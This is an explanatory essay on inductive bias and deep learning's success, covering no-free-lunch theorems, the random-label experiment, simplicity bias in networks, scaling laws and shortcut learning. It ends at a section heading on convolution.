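# Inductive biases and the success of deep learning: what made it work, and whether one idea was the breakthrough

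## Background: learning from examples, inductive bias and deep learning

Deep learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program adjusts a network of many layers of simple units until the network's outputs match a set of examples. Current systems for recognising images, transcribing speech and writing text all rely on it. The networks also do well on inputs that were not among the examples, and researchers still dispute why. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that the field has "no unified scientific framework that explains why or how", though they expect one to emerge.

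Much of the dispute is about inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one prediction over another when the training data allow both. Some researchers think that deep networks succeed because they favour simple functions. Others credit the structure that engineers build into the network, or the large amounts of data and computing power. Some hold that training many layers together was the one breakthrough and that everything later made use of it.

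### Learning from examples

A learner here is any procedure that takes a list of examples and returns a function. Each example pairs an input with its correct output, or label. CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark, has 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Researchers train on 50,000 of them and test on the other 10,000.

Training error is the share of training examples that the returned function gets wrong. Users care about its error on new examples from the same source, and its error on the test photographs is an estimate of this. Generalisation means accuracy on examples from that source that were not used in training.

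Low training error is easy to achieve and doesn't show that a model will work on new examples. *Lecture 6*, from an MIT course on deep learning (Isola, 2024), illustrates this with a filing cabinet that stores each training example in a drawer and looks up each input. Its training error is zero, but it can't classify a photograph that isn't in a drawer. Nobody could fill the cabinet with every possible image, because a CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 whole numbers from 0 to 255. That allows about 10<sup>7398</sup> images, and the training set has 50,000.

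### Why every learner needs an inductive bias

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the difficulty with a small example. Someone wants to predict whether a bowl of oats will be tasty from three yes/no features: its temperature, colour and smell. These features allow eight kinds of bowl, and the person has tried six of them and disliked them all.

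| Hot | Bright | Smelly | Tried? | f1 | f2 | f3 | f4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | yes | no | no | no | no |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | yes | no | no | no | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | yes | no | no | no | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | yes | no | no | no | no |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | yes | no | no | no | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | yes | no | no | no | no |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | no | no | no | tasty | tasty |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | no | no | tasty | no | tasty |

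There are 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 ways to give each of eight bowls one of two labels. Once six of the labels are known, four of these labelings remain, one for each way to label the other two bowls, and all four have zero training error. Whichever of the four a learner picks, it will be right about both of those bowls if its pick is the true labeling, right about one if either of two others is true, and wrong about both if the last is true.

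Most people would bet on f1, since every bowl so far was bad. The rule f4 is also short and sensible (oats are tasty when they are both hot and bright), and it fits the six training rows equally well because none of those bowls was both. A preference for f1 over f4 must therefore come from something other than the data.

Tom Mitchell, a computer scientist then at Rutgers University, made the general argument that a learner without bias cannot generalise in a 1980 technical report, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. He used "bias" for any ground, other than agreement with the training examples, on which a learner chooses one generalisation over another. An unbiased program would consider every possible yes-or-no function and keep all those that agree with the examples. For each remaining function that answers yes on an input outside the training set, another answers no there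 and agrees with it everywhere else. The remaining functions are therefore always evenly split on a new input, and the program can only repeat its examples.

A restriction bias limits which functions a learner can return. For example, a learner that fits only straight lines will never return a curve, whatever the data. A preference bias keeps every function available but favors some over others. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls these hard and soft biases and illustrates the soft kind with a high-degree polynomial in which terms with higher powers are penalized more. If the data lie on a line, the fit is a line, and it uses higher-power terms only when lower ones can't fit the data.

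### The no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, gave the point its best-known mathematical form. Count only errors on inputs outside the training set. Then for any two learning algorithms, loosely speaking, there are as many target functions on which A beats B as on which B beats A. For yes/no questions, the average error of every algorithm comes to one half:

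$$\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f\in F}\mathrm{err}_f(A)=\tfrac12$$

Here *F* is the set of all possible labellings of the inputs, |*F*| is the number of labellings, and err<sub>f</sub>(*A*) is the share of inputs outside the training set that algorithm *A* gets wrong when *f* is the true labelling. The average gives every labelling equal weight. Under the theorem, cross-validation, which picks whichever of several algorithms does best on held-out data, does only as well on average as "anti-cross-validation", which picks the one that does worst.

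The argument depends mostly on weighting all labellings equally, which assumes that the next label is a coin toss however many examples one has seen. Nobody could learn anything in such a world, so Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject the interpretation that all algorithms are equivalent. They keep the weaker claim, which needs no weighting, that every learner that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another learner does well.

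Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, treats equal weighting of problems as a tool for proofs, not as a description of the world. He emphasizes a different result, that an algorithm performs well to the extent that it is "aligned" with the distribution of problems it is actually used on. He also warns that knowing real problems are not uniformly distributed does not, by itself, show which algorithm to use.

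So the theorem establishes that a successful learner has a bias that suits its problems, but not which bias that is, how specific to a task it must be, or where the learner gets it. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that the theorem does not imply that each task needs a specially tailored learner, as practitioners have often thought. They measure the complexity of data by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Fewer than one in 500,000 random strings of bits can be shortened by 20 bits or more, whereas the labels of real datasets compress a great deal. The theorem's average is therefore almost entirely over patternless data. If real problems share structure, one broad bias might suit many of them.

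### The deep learning idea

Deep learning stacks many layers of adjustable units and trains them together, by gradient descent, on one objective. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a simple nonlinear function. The objective is a single number, such as the error in predicting the next word. Gradient descent computes how a small change in each weight would alter that number, shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. In *Deep Learning for AI*, their lecture for the 2018 Turing Award, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton call it very surprising that such a simple approach works so well with large training sets and huge amounts of computation. They call depth a key ingredient, because shallow networks do not work as well.

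The idea of deep learning is much older than its success. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, an efficient way to compute the weight changes in a network with several layers. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues used it to train a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image, to read handwritten digits. A deep convolutional network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012. The transformer, in which each position in a text can draw information from the others, followed in 2017. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI published scaling laws for language models and introduced GPT-3, a transformer far larger than its predecessors.

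A bias can enter such a system in at least five places:

- The architecture, meaning how the units connect and which weights they share. A convolutional network lacks most of the connections of a fully connected one and reuses its weights across the image, so it handles a cat in one corner much as it handles a cat in another.
- The initial weights. In a linear model with more weights than examples, each step of gradient descent adds some multiple of a training input to the weights. Any part of the starting point that no combination of training inputs can produce stays in the final answer.
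- The optimiser. Start that same linear model at zero, and among all the weight settings that fit the data exactly, gradient descent arrives at the one with the smallest sum of squares. Nobody asked for small weights; the procedure has that preference anyway. This is an optimiser bias.
- The training objective, which can contain an explicit penalty, like the one on the higher powers in Wilson's polynomial.
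- The data, including augmentation, the practice of adding altered copies of the examples. A network that trains on randomly shifted crops of each photograph learns to give them all the same label.

### The random-label experiment

For a long time the standard account of generalisation relied on restriction. Capacity measures how flexibly a set of functions can fit arbitrary labels. The central theorem of statistical learning theory is that if a set *H* has finite capacity and the sample is large enough, then with high probability

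$$|L_S(h)-L_{\mathcal{D}}(h)|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } h \text{ in } H,$$

where *L<sub>S</sub>* is training error and *L*<sub>𝒟</sub> is error on new examples. This holds whatever process produces the data. The intuition is about luck: every function in the set is one more chance of an accidental fit, and with few functions and many examples such accidents are rare.

Deep networks often have many more weights than training examples, which this account does not easily explain. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, which appeared at a conference in 2017, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed that gradient descent does not keep a network's effective capacity low by reaching only a small part of what the network can express. They replaced the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones and trained several ordinary networks without changing the training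 settings. The accuracies below, in per cent, come from runs without data augmentation or any penalty on the weights.

| Network | Weights | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
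| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

Guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy. The networks had memorised tens of thousands of meaningless labels, and training took only a small constant factor longer than with the true labels. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images and 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels without retuning.

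Limited capacity cannot explain why these networks generalise. If the functions that training can reach formed a low-capacity set, the theorem would apply to random labels as well as real ones, and training error would be close to the error on new examples. Random labels raise the error on new examples to 90%, so training error should also have been near 90%, but it was close to zero. The set is therefore large, even counting only the functions that gradient descent finds, and yet the same networks generalise on real labels. Only the labels changed between the two runs, so a property of the network or the optimiser that doesn't depend on the labels cannot explain the generalisation either.

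Zhang and colleagues also tested whether explicit regularisation, meaning deliberate measures against overfitting, explained the networks' success on new data instead. Random cropping and a weight penalty modestly raised the small Inception network's accuracy on the test photographs, from 85.75% to 89.05%. On ImageNet, removing all regularisation lowered accuracy by a substantial 18 points, although data augmentation alone recovered 13 of them. The network without regularisation still scored 59.8%, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

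All four networks in the table fit the true training labels perfectly, but their accuracy on new photographs ranges from about 50% to 86%. The three-layer fully connected network has more weights than the small Inception network, yet its accuracy is 33 points lower. Architecture is the obvious candidate to explain these differences, since fit and size do not.

None of this contradicts the classical theorem. As Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, point out, low capacity is a condition for a guarantee that holds in every possible world, and a learner can succeed in this world without one. Wilson goes further and denies that the result called for new theory. An older kind of bound replaces the size of the set with a weight *P(h)* that one assigns to each function before seeing the data:

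$$R(h)-\hat R(h)\le\Delta\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{1}{\delta\,P(h)}}$$

Here *R* is the expected error on new data, *R̂* the training error, Δ the range that errors can take, *n* the number of examples and δ the probability that the bound fails. The bound gives a good guarantee for a function with a high prior weight, however many other functions are considered. Wilson also shows that a Gaussian process, which involves no deep network, reproduces the CIFAR-10 pattern of fitting noisy labels perfectly and still generalising reasonably well.

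Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that such a bound is tight only if the functions that fit real data had high weight to begin with, which is an assumption about the world. Both sides accept that capacity does not explain the success of interpolating networks, which fit every training example exactly, and that some preference among the functions that fit must explain it. They differ over whether calling that preference "simplicity" explains why it works.

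Zhang and colleagues examined whether the optimiser's tendency to find small weights could explain generalisation, using a linear model for recognising handwritten digits. A preprocessing step cut the test error from 1.2% to 0.6% but raised the norm of the solution, a measure of the overall size of its weights, from about 220 to 390. Since the solution with larger weights generalised better, they concluded that the norm is only a very small part of the explanation.

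### Scaling laws

The random-label experiment compares networks at one size. To compare methods across sizes, researchers fit a scaling law, a formula for how error falls as networks and datasets grow. The usual form comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

$$L=L_0+\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

*L* is the error in predicting text, *N* is the number of weights, and *D* is the number of tokens, or word pieces, in the training data. *L*<sub>0</sub> is the error that remains however large *N* and *D* become. The exponents *a* and *b* set how fast the error falls as *N* and *D* grow, and the constants *A* and *B* set the level it falls from.

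*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports a refit with a floor of about 1.87, *A* of about 521, *B* of about 1,488 and 0.353 for both exponents. With these numbers, ten times as many weights cut the term *A/N<sup>a</sup>* by a little more than half. A new method that halves *A* is worth about seven times as many weights at every size. A method that raises *a* from 0.353 to 0.40 is worth a factor of 16 at a billion weights and 41 at a trillion. Improving a constant therefore saves a fixed multiple of resources, while improving an exponent saves a multiple that grows with size, until the old method can no longer match the new one in practice.

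In practice, two kinds of model can differ more in the constant of their scaling laws than in the exponent. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compares ordinary language models, which write one token after another, with diffusion models, which refine many tokens at once. The exponents are similar, so the best model size and the best amount of data grow at similar rates for both. For a given compute budget, however, the diffusion models need 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data and a correspondingly smaller network.

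These fits need some caution. The 2020 scaling laws led developers to build models that were too large for their data because, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the laws were extrapolated from the early part of training runs. The 2022 law recommends about 20 tokens per weight, while GPT-3 was trained on between one and two. The 2022 law has limits too. In tests in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), its predictions got worse as the gap in compute grew between the small runs used to fit it and the large runs it had to predict. So a small difference between two exponents, measured on small models, is weak evidence about large ones.

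### Two separate questions

Why trained networks generalise and what deserves credit for the field's progress are separate questions, though people often argue about them as if they were one. Researchers can study the mechanism of generalisation in a single network on a single dataset by changing the labels, the architecture or the optimiser and keeping the rest fixed. Assigning credit requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without a given idea, dataset or machine, and no single experiment can settle that.

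The causes of deep learning's success can differ from the reasons its networks generalise. Bengio and colleagues name a collection of more than a million labelled images and the efficient use of several graphics processors as the keys to the 2012 ImageNet result. Faster processors may deserve much of the credit for that result, but they do not explain generalisation, because they do not bias a network towards one function over another. Conversely, a bias shared by the networks of 1989 and 2020 may be indispensable to both without explaining any of the difference between them.

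## The view that networks succeed because they favour simple functions

Capacity does not explain why networks generalise, so the explanation must be some preference among the functions that fit the training data. One widely held view is that networks favour simple functions, and that this helps because most of the problems people give them have simple answers. The explanation needs both claims, because a learner that favours simple functions will do badly on a problem with a complicated answer.

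Holders of this view usually measure simplicity by description length. The Kolmogorov complexity *K(f)* of a function is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it, in some fixed programming language. No procedure can calculate this length for every function, so experimenters use substitutes, such as the size of a compressed file. For a yes/no function with 128 possible inputs, they write the answers as a string of zeros and ones and apply Lempel-Ziv compression, which finds repeated stretches. The string compresses to almost nothing if the function always answers no, and hardly at all if the answers are chosen by coin toss.

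### The map from weights to functions

Each setting of a network's weights makes it compute some function, and many settings give the same one. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied how much functions differ in the share of weight settings that produce them. A search through the weights is likely to find a function with a large share.

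The experimenters used a small network with seven yes/no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one yes/no output. Seven yes/no inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2<sup>128</sup> possible functions, or about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup>. The network can express almost all of them. The experimenters drew random weights up to ten billion times, with no training, and counted how often each function appeared. Some appeared very often, although none would be expected to appear twice if all functions were equally likely. The frequency of the *r*-th most common function closely followed the formula 1/(*r* ln 2<sup>128</sup>). Under this formula, the most common function accounts for about one draw in 89, and the rarest are about 39 orders of magnitude less likely. All the frequent functions had low Lempel-Ziv complexity.

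An upper bound from earlier work by Kamaludin Dingle and colleagues describes the pattern:

$$P(f)\le 2^{-a\tilde K(f)+b}$$

*P(f)* is the probability that random weights give the function *f*, *K̃(f)* approximates the Kolmogorov complexity of *f*, and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the network but not on *f*. The upper bound on a function's probability falls exponentially with its description length, halving with each extra bit if *a* is 1.

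Anyone who knows the network's layout could in principle work out how often each function comes up and give the frequent ones short code words, as Morse code gives the letter E a single dot. A function with probability *P* would get a code word of about log<sub>2</sub>(1/*P*) bits. The code word and a description of the layout together specify the function. The layout takes few bits to describe, so every frequent function has a short description, and a function without one must be rare.

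The argument gives only an upper bound on how often a network produces a given function. A network that produced all functions equally often would satisfy it too, and Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that it does not prove that any map is biased. The evidence that networks are biased comes from experiments. The same group found a similar pattern in a four-layer convolutional network that labelled 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, where random weights produced simpler labellings more often.

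The small network's error on new inputs rose with the complexity of the function it was trained to learn, and it generalised poorly on random functions. A simplicity bias would produce this result. But the experiment varied only the target function, not the bias, so some other property of the network could explain its success on simple functions.

### Weakening the bias on purpose

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues raise this criticism of the earlier work, which two of them co-wrote. They also describe a way to change the bias. Their method depends on the activation function, the nonlinear step that each unit applies to its weighted sum. The usual choice is the ReLU, which outputs zero for a negative sum and leaves a positive sum unchanged. Mingard and colleagues used tanh, an S-shaped curve that flattens at −1 and 1.

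In a deep tanh network, the bias towards simple functions depends strongly on the spread of the initial random weights. If the spread is small, two similar inputs stay similar as they pass through the layers. If it is large, small differences grow from layer to layer until similar inputs receive unrelated outputs. Random networks in this state, called the chaotic regime, compute more complex functions. In ReLU networks, the spread hardly affects the bias.

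The test again used functions of seven yes/no inputs, this time with a ten-layer network. Mingard and colleagues trained the network on 64 of the 128 possible input combinations until it made no errors, then tested it on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random starts for each setting. About 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than guessing on the test combinations.

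On simple target functions, networks whose initial weights had a standard deviation of 1 made far fewer test errors than networks whose initial weights had a standard deviation of 8. The gap narrowed as the targets became more complex, and on very complex targets both did poorly. When they made errors, the networks with smaller initial weights had typically learned a function simpler than the target, while those with larger weights had typically learned a more complex one.

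The chaotic network still had a strong bias. By the experimenters' estimate, its simplest functions were about 10<sup>25</sup> times more probable than the average function. This wasn't enough because complex functions are so numerous. The number of functions with complexity *K* grows roughly as 2<sup>*K*</sup>. Suppose that each one has a probability proportional to 2<sup>−α*K*</sup>. The total probability of all functions at that level of complexity is then proportional to

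$$2^{K}\times 2^{-\alpha K}=2^{(1-\alpha)K}.$$

With α = 1 the two effects cancel, and random weights are as likely to give a function of 20 bits as one of 120 bits. With α = 0.9, functions of 120 bits are together about 1,000 times as likely as functions of 20 bits, so this slightly weaker bias gives mostly complex functions. Samples from the two untrained networks showed the same difference, with total probability nearly equal across complexities in the first and much higher for complex functions in the second.

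Mingard and colleagues then used these measurements to predict which functions training would produce. A function that is wrong on a share ε of all inputs has a chance of about (1 − ε)<sup>*m*</sup> of fitting *m* random training examples. They multiplied this chance by the function's probability under random weights to get a forecast, assuming that gradient descent finds each fitting function about as often as random sampling would. The forecasts captured the main trends in the complexity of the functions that trained networks learned, for both kinds of network and for several targets and training set sizes. This is better evidence than a correlation because the probabilities came from untrained networks.

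Fully connected networks trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs also generalised worse when their initial weights were larger or when layers were added in the chaotic regime. These networks are too large for the full forecast, so the argument here depends on their resemblance to the small system.

However, the intervention changes smoothness as well as description length. A chaotic network gives unrelated outputs for similar inputs, so the results fit a preference for smooth functions about as well as a preference for short programs. In these experiments, smooth functions mostly also have short descriptions.

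Mingard and colleagues also limit their claim to explaining why a network with far more weights than training examples generalises at all. They treat why one such network does better than another as a separate question, which their account does not address.

### Soft biases and the countable-hypothesis bound

Wilson reaches a similar conclusion through a theorem. He argues that a learner should be able to represent almost any function but have a soft preference for simple ones, and that this combination explains the supposedly mysterious behaviour of deep networks. In his test with polynomials, a 15th-order polynomial with heavier penalties on its higher powers matched or beat both a 2nd-order polynomial and an unpenalised 15th-order one, for every target and every amount of data he tried. The 2nd-order model's hard limit helped only when the target was simple.

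The theorem is the bound with prior weights *P(h)* from the discussion of random labels, known as the countable-hypothesis bound. For error rates, which lie between 0 and 1, the amount that it adds to the training error on *n* examples is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}.$$

If the weights add up to at most 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guarantee holds for every function at once.

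The proof uses a standard result about averages. For a single function chosen in advance, the chance that its training error falls below its true error by more than ε is at most e<sup>−2*n*ε²</sup>. The proof then divides a total failure probability of δ among the functions, giving each the share δ*P(h)*. Setting e<sup>−2*n*ε²</sup> equal to that share and solving for ε gives the square root in the bound. The shares add up to no more than δ, however many functions there are, so having an enormous number of low-weight functions to choose from does not loosen the bound for the others.

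To turn this into a statement about simplicity, one lets the weight halve with each bit of description, so that a function of *k* bits has *P(h)* = 2<sup>−*k*</sup>. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the bound adds the following amounts to the training error:

| Description of the function | Amount added to training error |
|---|---|
| 100 bits | 0.06 |
| 1,000 bits | 0.19 |
| 10,000 bits | 0.59 |
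| 33,000 bits | 1.07 |

A function of 100 bits that fits all the examples has a true error of at most about 6%. For a function of 10,000 bits, the bound rises to 59%. The last row shows roughly the number of bits needed to store 10,000 random labels from ten classes. The bound there is above 1, which no error rate can exceed, so it guarantees nothing for a network that has memorised random labels. Unlike capacity, the bound can therefore differ between the two cases in the random-label experiment.

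The strength of the bound depends on how far a trained network can be compressed. At the common 32 bits per weight, the uncompressed description of the small Inception network from that experiment takes 53 million bits, and the bound on its error comes to about 19, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Wilson's procedure is to train the network by any method, compress it, and put the size of the compressed file into the formula. He cites Sanae Lotfi and colleagues, who used bounds of this family to show with 95% confidence that a network with millions of weights has an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. He also reports that larger networks can take up less memory after training and compression than smaller ones, which would help explain why adding weights often improves generalisation.

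### Simplicity depends on the language

Which functions are simple can depend on the language used to describe them. In ordinary *x* and *y* coordinates, a straight line has a shorter formula than a circle. In polar coordinates, a circle around the origin can be written as *r* = 1, while most lines need a trigonometric expression. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that no fact about which functions are simple holds under every encoding. Measuring simplicity by the number of adjustable parameters doesn't avoid the problem. The curves sin(α*x*) have only one, α, yet varying it can produce every possible yes/no labelling of any number of suitably placed points.

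The standard reply is that description lengths in any two general-purpose programming languages differ by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. This constant matters little for very long descriptions. But in the seven-input experiments, the complete table of a function's answers is only 128 bits long, and the translator could easily be longer.

A better reply comes from experiments in which Valle Pérez and colleagues found that a function's probability under random weights correlates with several measures of simplicity, including the length of the shortest logical formula for it and how rarely its output changes when one input flips. These measures detect different regularities, and the researchers leave open which best captures the regularity of real problems. Choosing a measure is even harder for large networks. According to *Quantifying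 and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026), exact results, such as the preference for the smallest weights, hold mostly in restricted settings, while description length applies to everything but is difficult to measure for a network. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) adds that earlier measurements of the bias relied on carefully controlled datasets.

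The dependence on language also limits what the countable-hypothesis bound explains, because simplicity enters the bound only through the choice of weights. If someone gave the highest weights to bizarre functions, the theorem would still be true, but its guarantees would be useless for the networks people actually train. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that links the simplicity of an individual function to generalisation as classical theory links the capacity of a set to it. The fact that trained networks compress well enough for a useful guarantee is therefore an observation about networks and real data, and it needs its own explanation.

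### Whether real problems have simple answers

The claim about the world, that the labels of real datasets can be compressed, comes from Goldblum and colleagues' answer to the no-free-lunch theorem. They show this by using trained networks as compressors. A label from ten classes normally takes 3.3 bits to store, so the 50,000 training labels of CIFAR-10 take about 166,000 bits. If a classifier assigns probability *p* to the correct label, a suitable code can store that label in log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p*) bits, which is 0.15 bits when *p* is 0.9. If *p* were 0.9 for every image, the labels would take about 7,600 bits, plus the bits needed to describe the classifier. Goldblum and colleagues used real classifiers and included their compressed size, and the totals were well below the plain encoding for image datasets and for most of the tabular datasets they tried.

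They then looked for a matching preference for simplicity in networks, including on data the networks were not designed for. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks, turned each row into a small image with one pixel per column, and trained convolutional networks on these images. The pixels had no meaningful arrangement, so a bias towards local visual patterns should have been a handicap. The networks still generalised well, and a bound based on their compressed size came close to their error on test data.

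The tests on language models used number sequences with known formulas. The formula (2 + *i*) × *i*, for example, gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the shortest formula for it grew longer, and the largest version favoured simple sequences more strongly than the smallest. GPT-2 models with random weights, which had not been trained on any text, also produced simple, repetitive sequences far more often than would be expected by chance. This suggests that the preference does not come from the training text alone, although training strengthened it.

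Explaining the success of networks by the compressibility of labels is partly circular, because researchers learned that the labels of CIFAR-10 have a short description from a network that found one. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue more generally that the success of machine learning may be evidence that the world is simple, but that simplicity can't then explain the success without independent support. They say this support could come from the way people collect and classify data, which may itself produce datasets with simple patterns, or from a specific domain. Robert Batterman and James Woodward, for instance, attribute success on photographs to particular statistical regularities in natural images, though it is unclear whether these regularities should be called simple.

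### The bias depends on the activation function

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) found many architectures that lack a preference for simple functions. They gave networks random weights, evaluated each on a grid of inputs, and measured the complexity of the resulting pattern by how fast it oscillates, the order of the polynomials needed to describe it, and how well it compresses. The three measures agreed closely.

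ReLU networks produced simple patterns at every depth and weight size, while networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine activations produced increasingly complex patterns as depth or weights grew. Two common components limited this increase in complexity. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low at any depth, and layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside a layer, removed the effect of large weights. The number of units per layer made no difference. So if larger networks compress better after training, as Wilson reports, the width of the untrained network is probably not the reason.

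The same group built a network as a weighted sum of sine waves, with random weights that gave all frequencies equal importance. It trained by gradient descent like any other network but was practically useless.

They also trained networks on a more intricate task, labelling lists of whole numbers from 0 to 15 according to the remainder when the list's sum is divided by 10, 7 or 4. Smaller divisors make the label alternate faster as the sum grows. A ReLU network learned the version with 10, but with 7 and 4 it failed on new examples even when it could fit the training examples perfectly. Some networks with other activation functions learned all three versions after the experimenters tuned a multiplier that shifts the bias towards complexity. Others failed at every setting, so a bias towards the right level of complexity isn't enough to learn the task.

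These results count against the idea that neural networks inherently favour simple functions, but they support the idea that this bias matters, because changing it changed which problems the networks could generalise on. Teney and colleagues suggest that ReLUs, residual connections and layer normalisation became popular because they suit real data. If so, researchers unknowingly selected the bias by trial and error.

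Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, tested how well the bias towards simple functions suits different kinds of data. An inner loop trained a network from new random weights with a fixed activation function, and an outer loop adjusted the function's shape to improve accuracy on held-out examples. On four standard image collections, the learned activations brought almost no gain. When the search started from the ReLU, it ended at a curve very similar to the GeLU, a smooth variant already in wide use.

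Learned activations helped substantially on other problems. They improved accuracy when networks had to predict an image's class number as a quantity instead of choosing among ten classes, and the improved networks computed more complex functions. On 16 tabular datasets, ordinary fully connected networks mostly did worse than boosted decision trees, a method that splits the data by a series of thresholds, but networks with learned activations did about as well as the trees. Small changes in a column of a table, such as the day of the week, can change the answer abruptly, and such jumps are hard for ReLU networks to learn.

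This only appears to conflict with the success of Goldblum's convolutional networks on tables. Goldblum and colleagues showed that a general preference for simplicity lets a network do much better than guessing on unfamiliar data. Teney and colleagues showed that a weaker preference does better still on some of these tables, so a broad bias can be good enough for many problems without being the best for each.

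### Simple rules that are shortcuts

A network can also fit the data by relying on a simple feature that happens to predict the training labels, while ignoring the more complex feature its designers had in mind. This is called shortcut learning. For example, a classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them will do well on cows in pastures but fail on cows on a beach.

Teney and colleagues produced the effect in 2024. They placed a band of colour next to images of handwritten digits and made the training labels proportional to both the digit and the strength of the colour, so either feature was enough to fit the data. To see which feature a network had used, they tested it on images in which only the digit, or only the colour, still matched the label. Networks with a bias towards low complexity relied on the colour. Those with a bias towards moderately higher complexity learned the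 digits, but accuracy on the digits fell when the preferred complexity was higher still.

In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) treat the preference for simple functions as a trade-off in description length. The best summary of a dataset minimises the bits needed to state a rule plus the bits needed to correct its mistakes. Suppose that a shortcut takes 50 bits to state and is right on 90% of yes/no examples, while the intended rule takes 1,000 bits and is right on 99%. Correcting the shortcut takes about 0.47 bits per example, and correcting the intended rule takes about 0.08. The intended rule saves 0.39 bits per example, which offsets its extra 950 bits after roughly 2,450 examples. On a partly artificial benchmark, Marty and colleagues found that networks moved from simple to complex features as this account predicts. More data of the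 same kind can therefore lead a network to abandon a shortcut, but only if the shortcut makes more mistakes on the training data than the intended rule.

For hard problems, some researchers would reverse the preference for simple functions. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a problem which took evolution millions of years to solve and has puzzled engineers for decades is unlikely to have a trivial solution, so an easy solution deserves suspicion. It proposes testing datasets with a small, weak network. If that network does well on a supposedly difficult dataset, the dataset probably contains a shortcut.

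Shortcuts are compatible with the simplicity account of ordinary test accuracy. The coloured band works well on new images from the same source, and the countable-hypothesis bound covers only such images. But shortcuts show that the preference for simple functions that explains success on a test set can cause failure when conditions change.

### Why a shared bias cannot explain deep learning's lead

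Penalised polynomials and linear models can fit noise and still generalise on structured data, as can the Gaussian process that Wilson fitted to CIFAR-10, so he concludes that deep networks are not special in this respect. But deep networks did much better than these methods on problems such as ImageNet. If the other methods also have a soft preference for simple functions, that preference can't by itself explain the difference.

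One could answer that networks have a stronger bias towards simple functions than other methods do, or one that suits natural data better. Wilson thinks this is possible and points out that networks work across an unusually wide range of problems. Testing this would require comparing methods on a common measure of simplicity, and the disagreement about languages shows how hard it is to find one.

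Wilson himself gives most of the credit for the difference to representation learning, also called feature learning. Many older methods compute a weighted sum of fixed features of the input:

$$f(x)=w^{\top}\phi(x)$$

In a model with fixed features φ, training adjusts only the weights *w*. In a neural network the features have adjustable weights *v* too, so the function becomes *w*<sup>⊤</sup>φ(*x*, *v*), and training changes which inputs the network treats as similar. Wilson's example is estimating the angle at which a face is turned. Two photographs of different people at the same angle may differ in almost every pixel, and a method that compares pixels will treat them as unrelated. A network trained to predict the angle can learn an internal representation in which they are close together, and can then estimate angles missing from its training data. Mingard and colleagues likewise expect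 feature learning to be important in explaining why deep networks outperform other methods on large datasets, and they attribute it more to gradient descent than to the bias that exists before training.

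## Two views of built-in structure: design it in, or let data and compute supply it

A general preference for simple functions doesn't obviously explain why convolutional networks recognise new photographs so much better than fully connected ones. Some researchers conclude that engineers should build what they know about a problem into the network. Others think built-in knowledge helps for a while, but that general learning methods work better once they have enough data and computing power.

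### What convolution builds in

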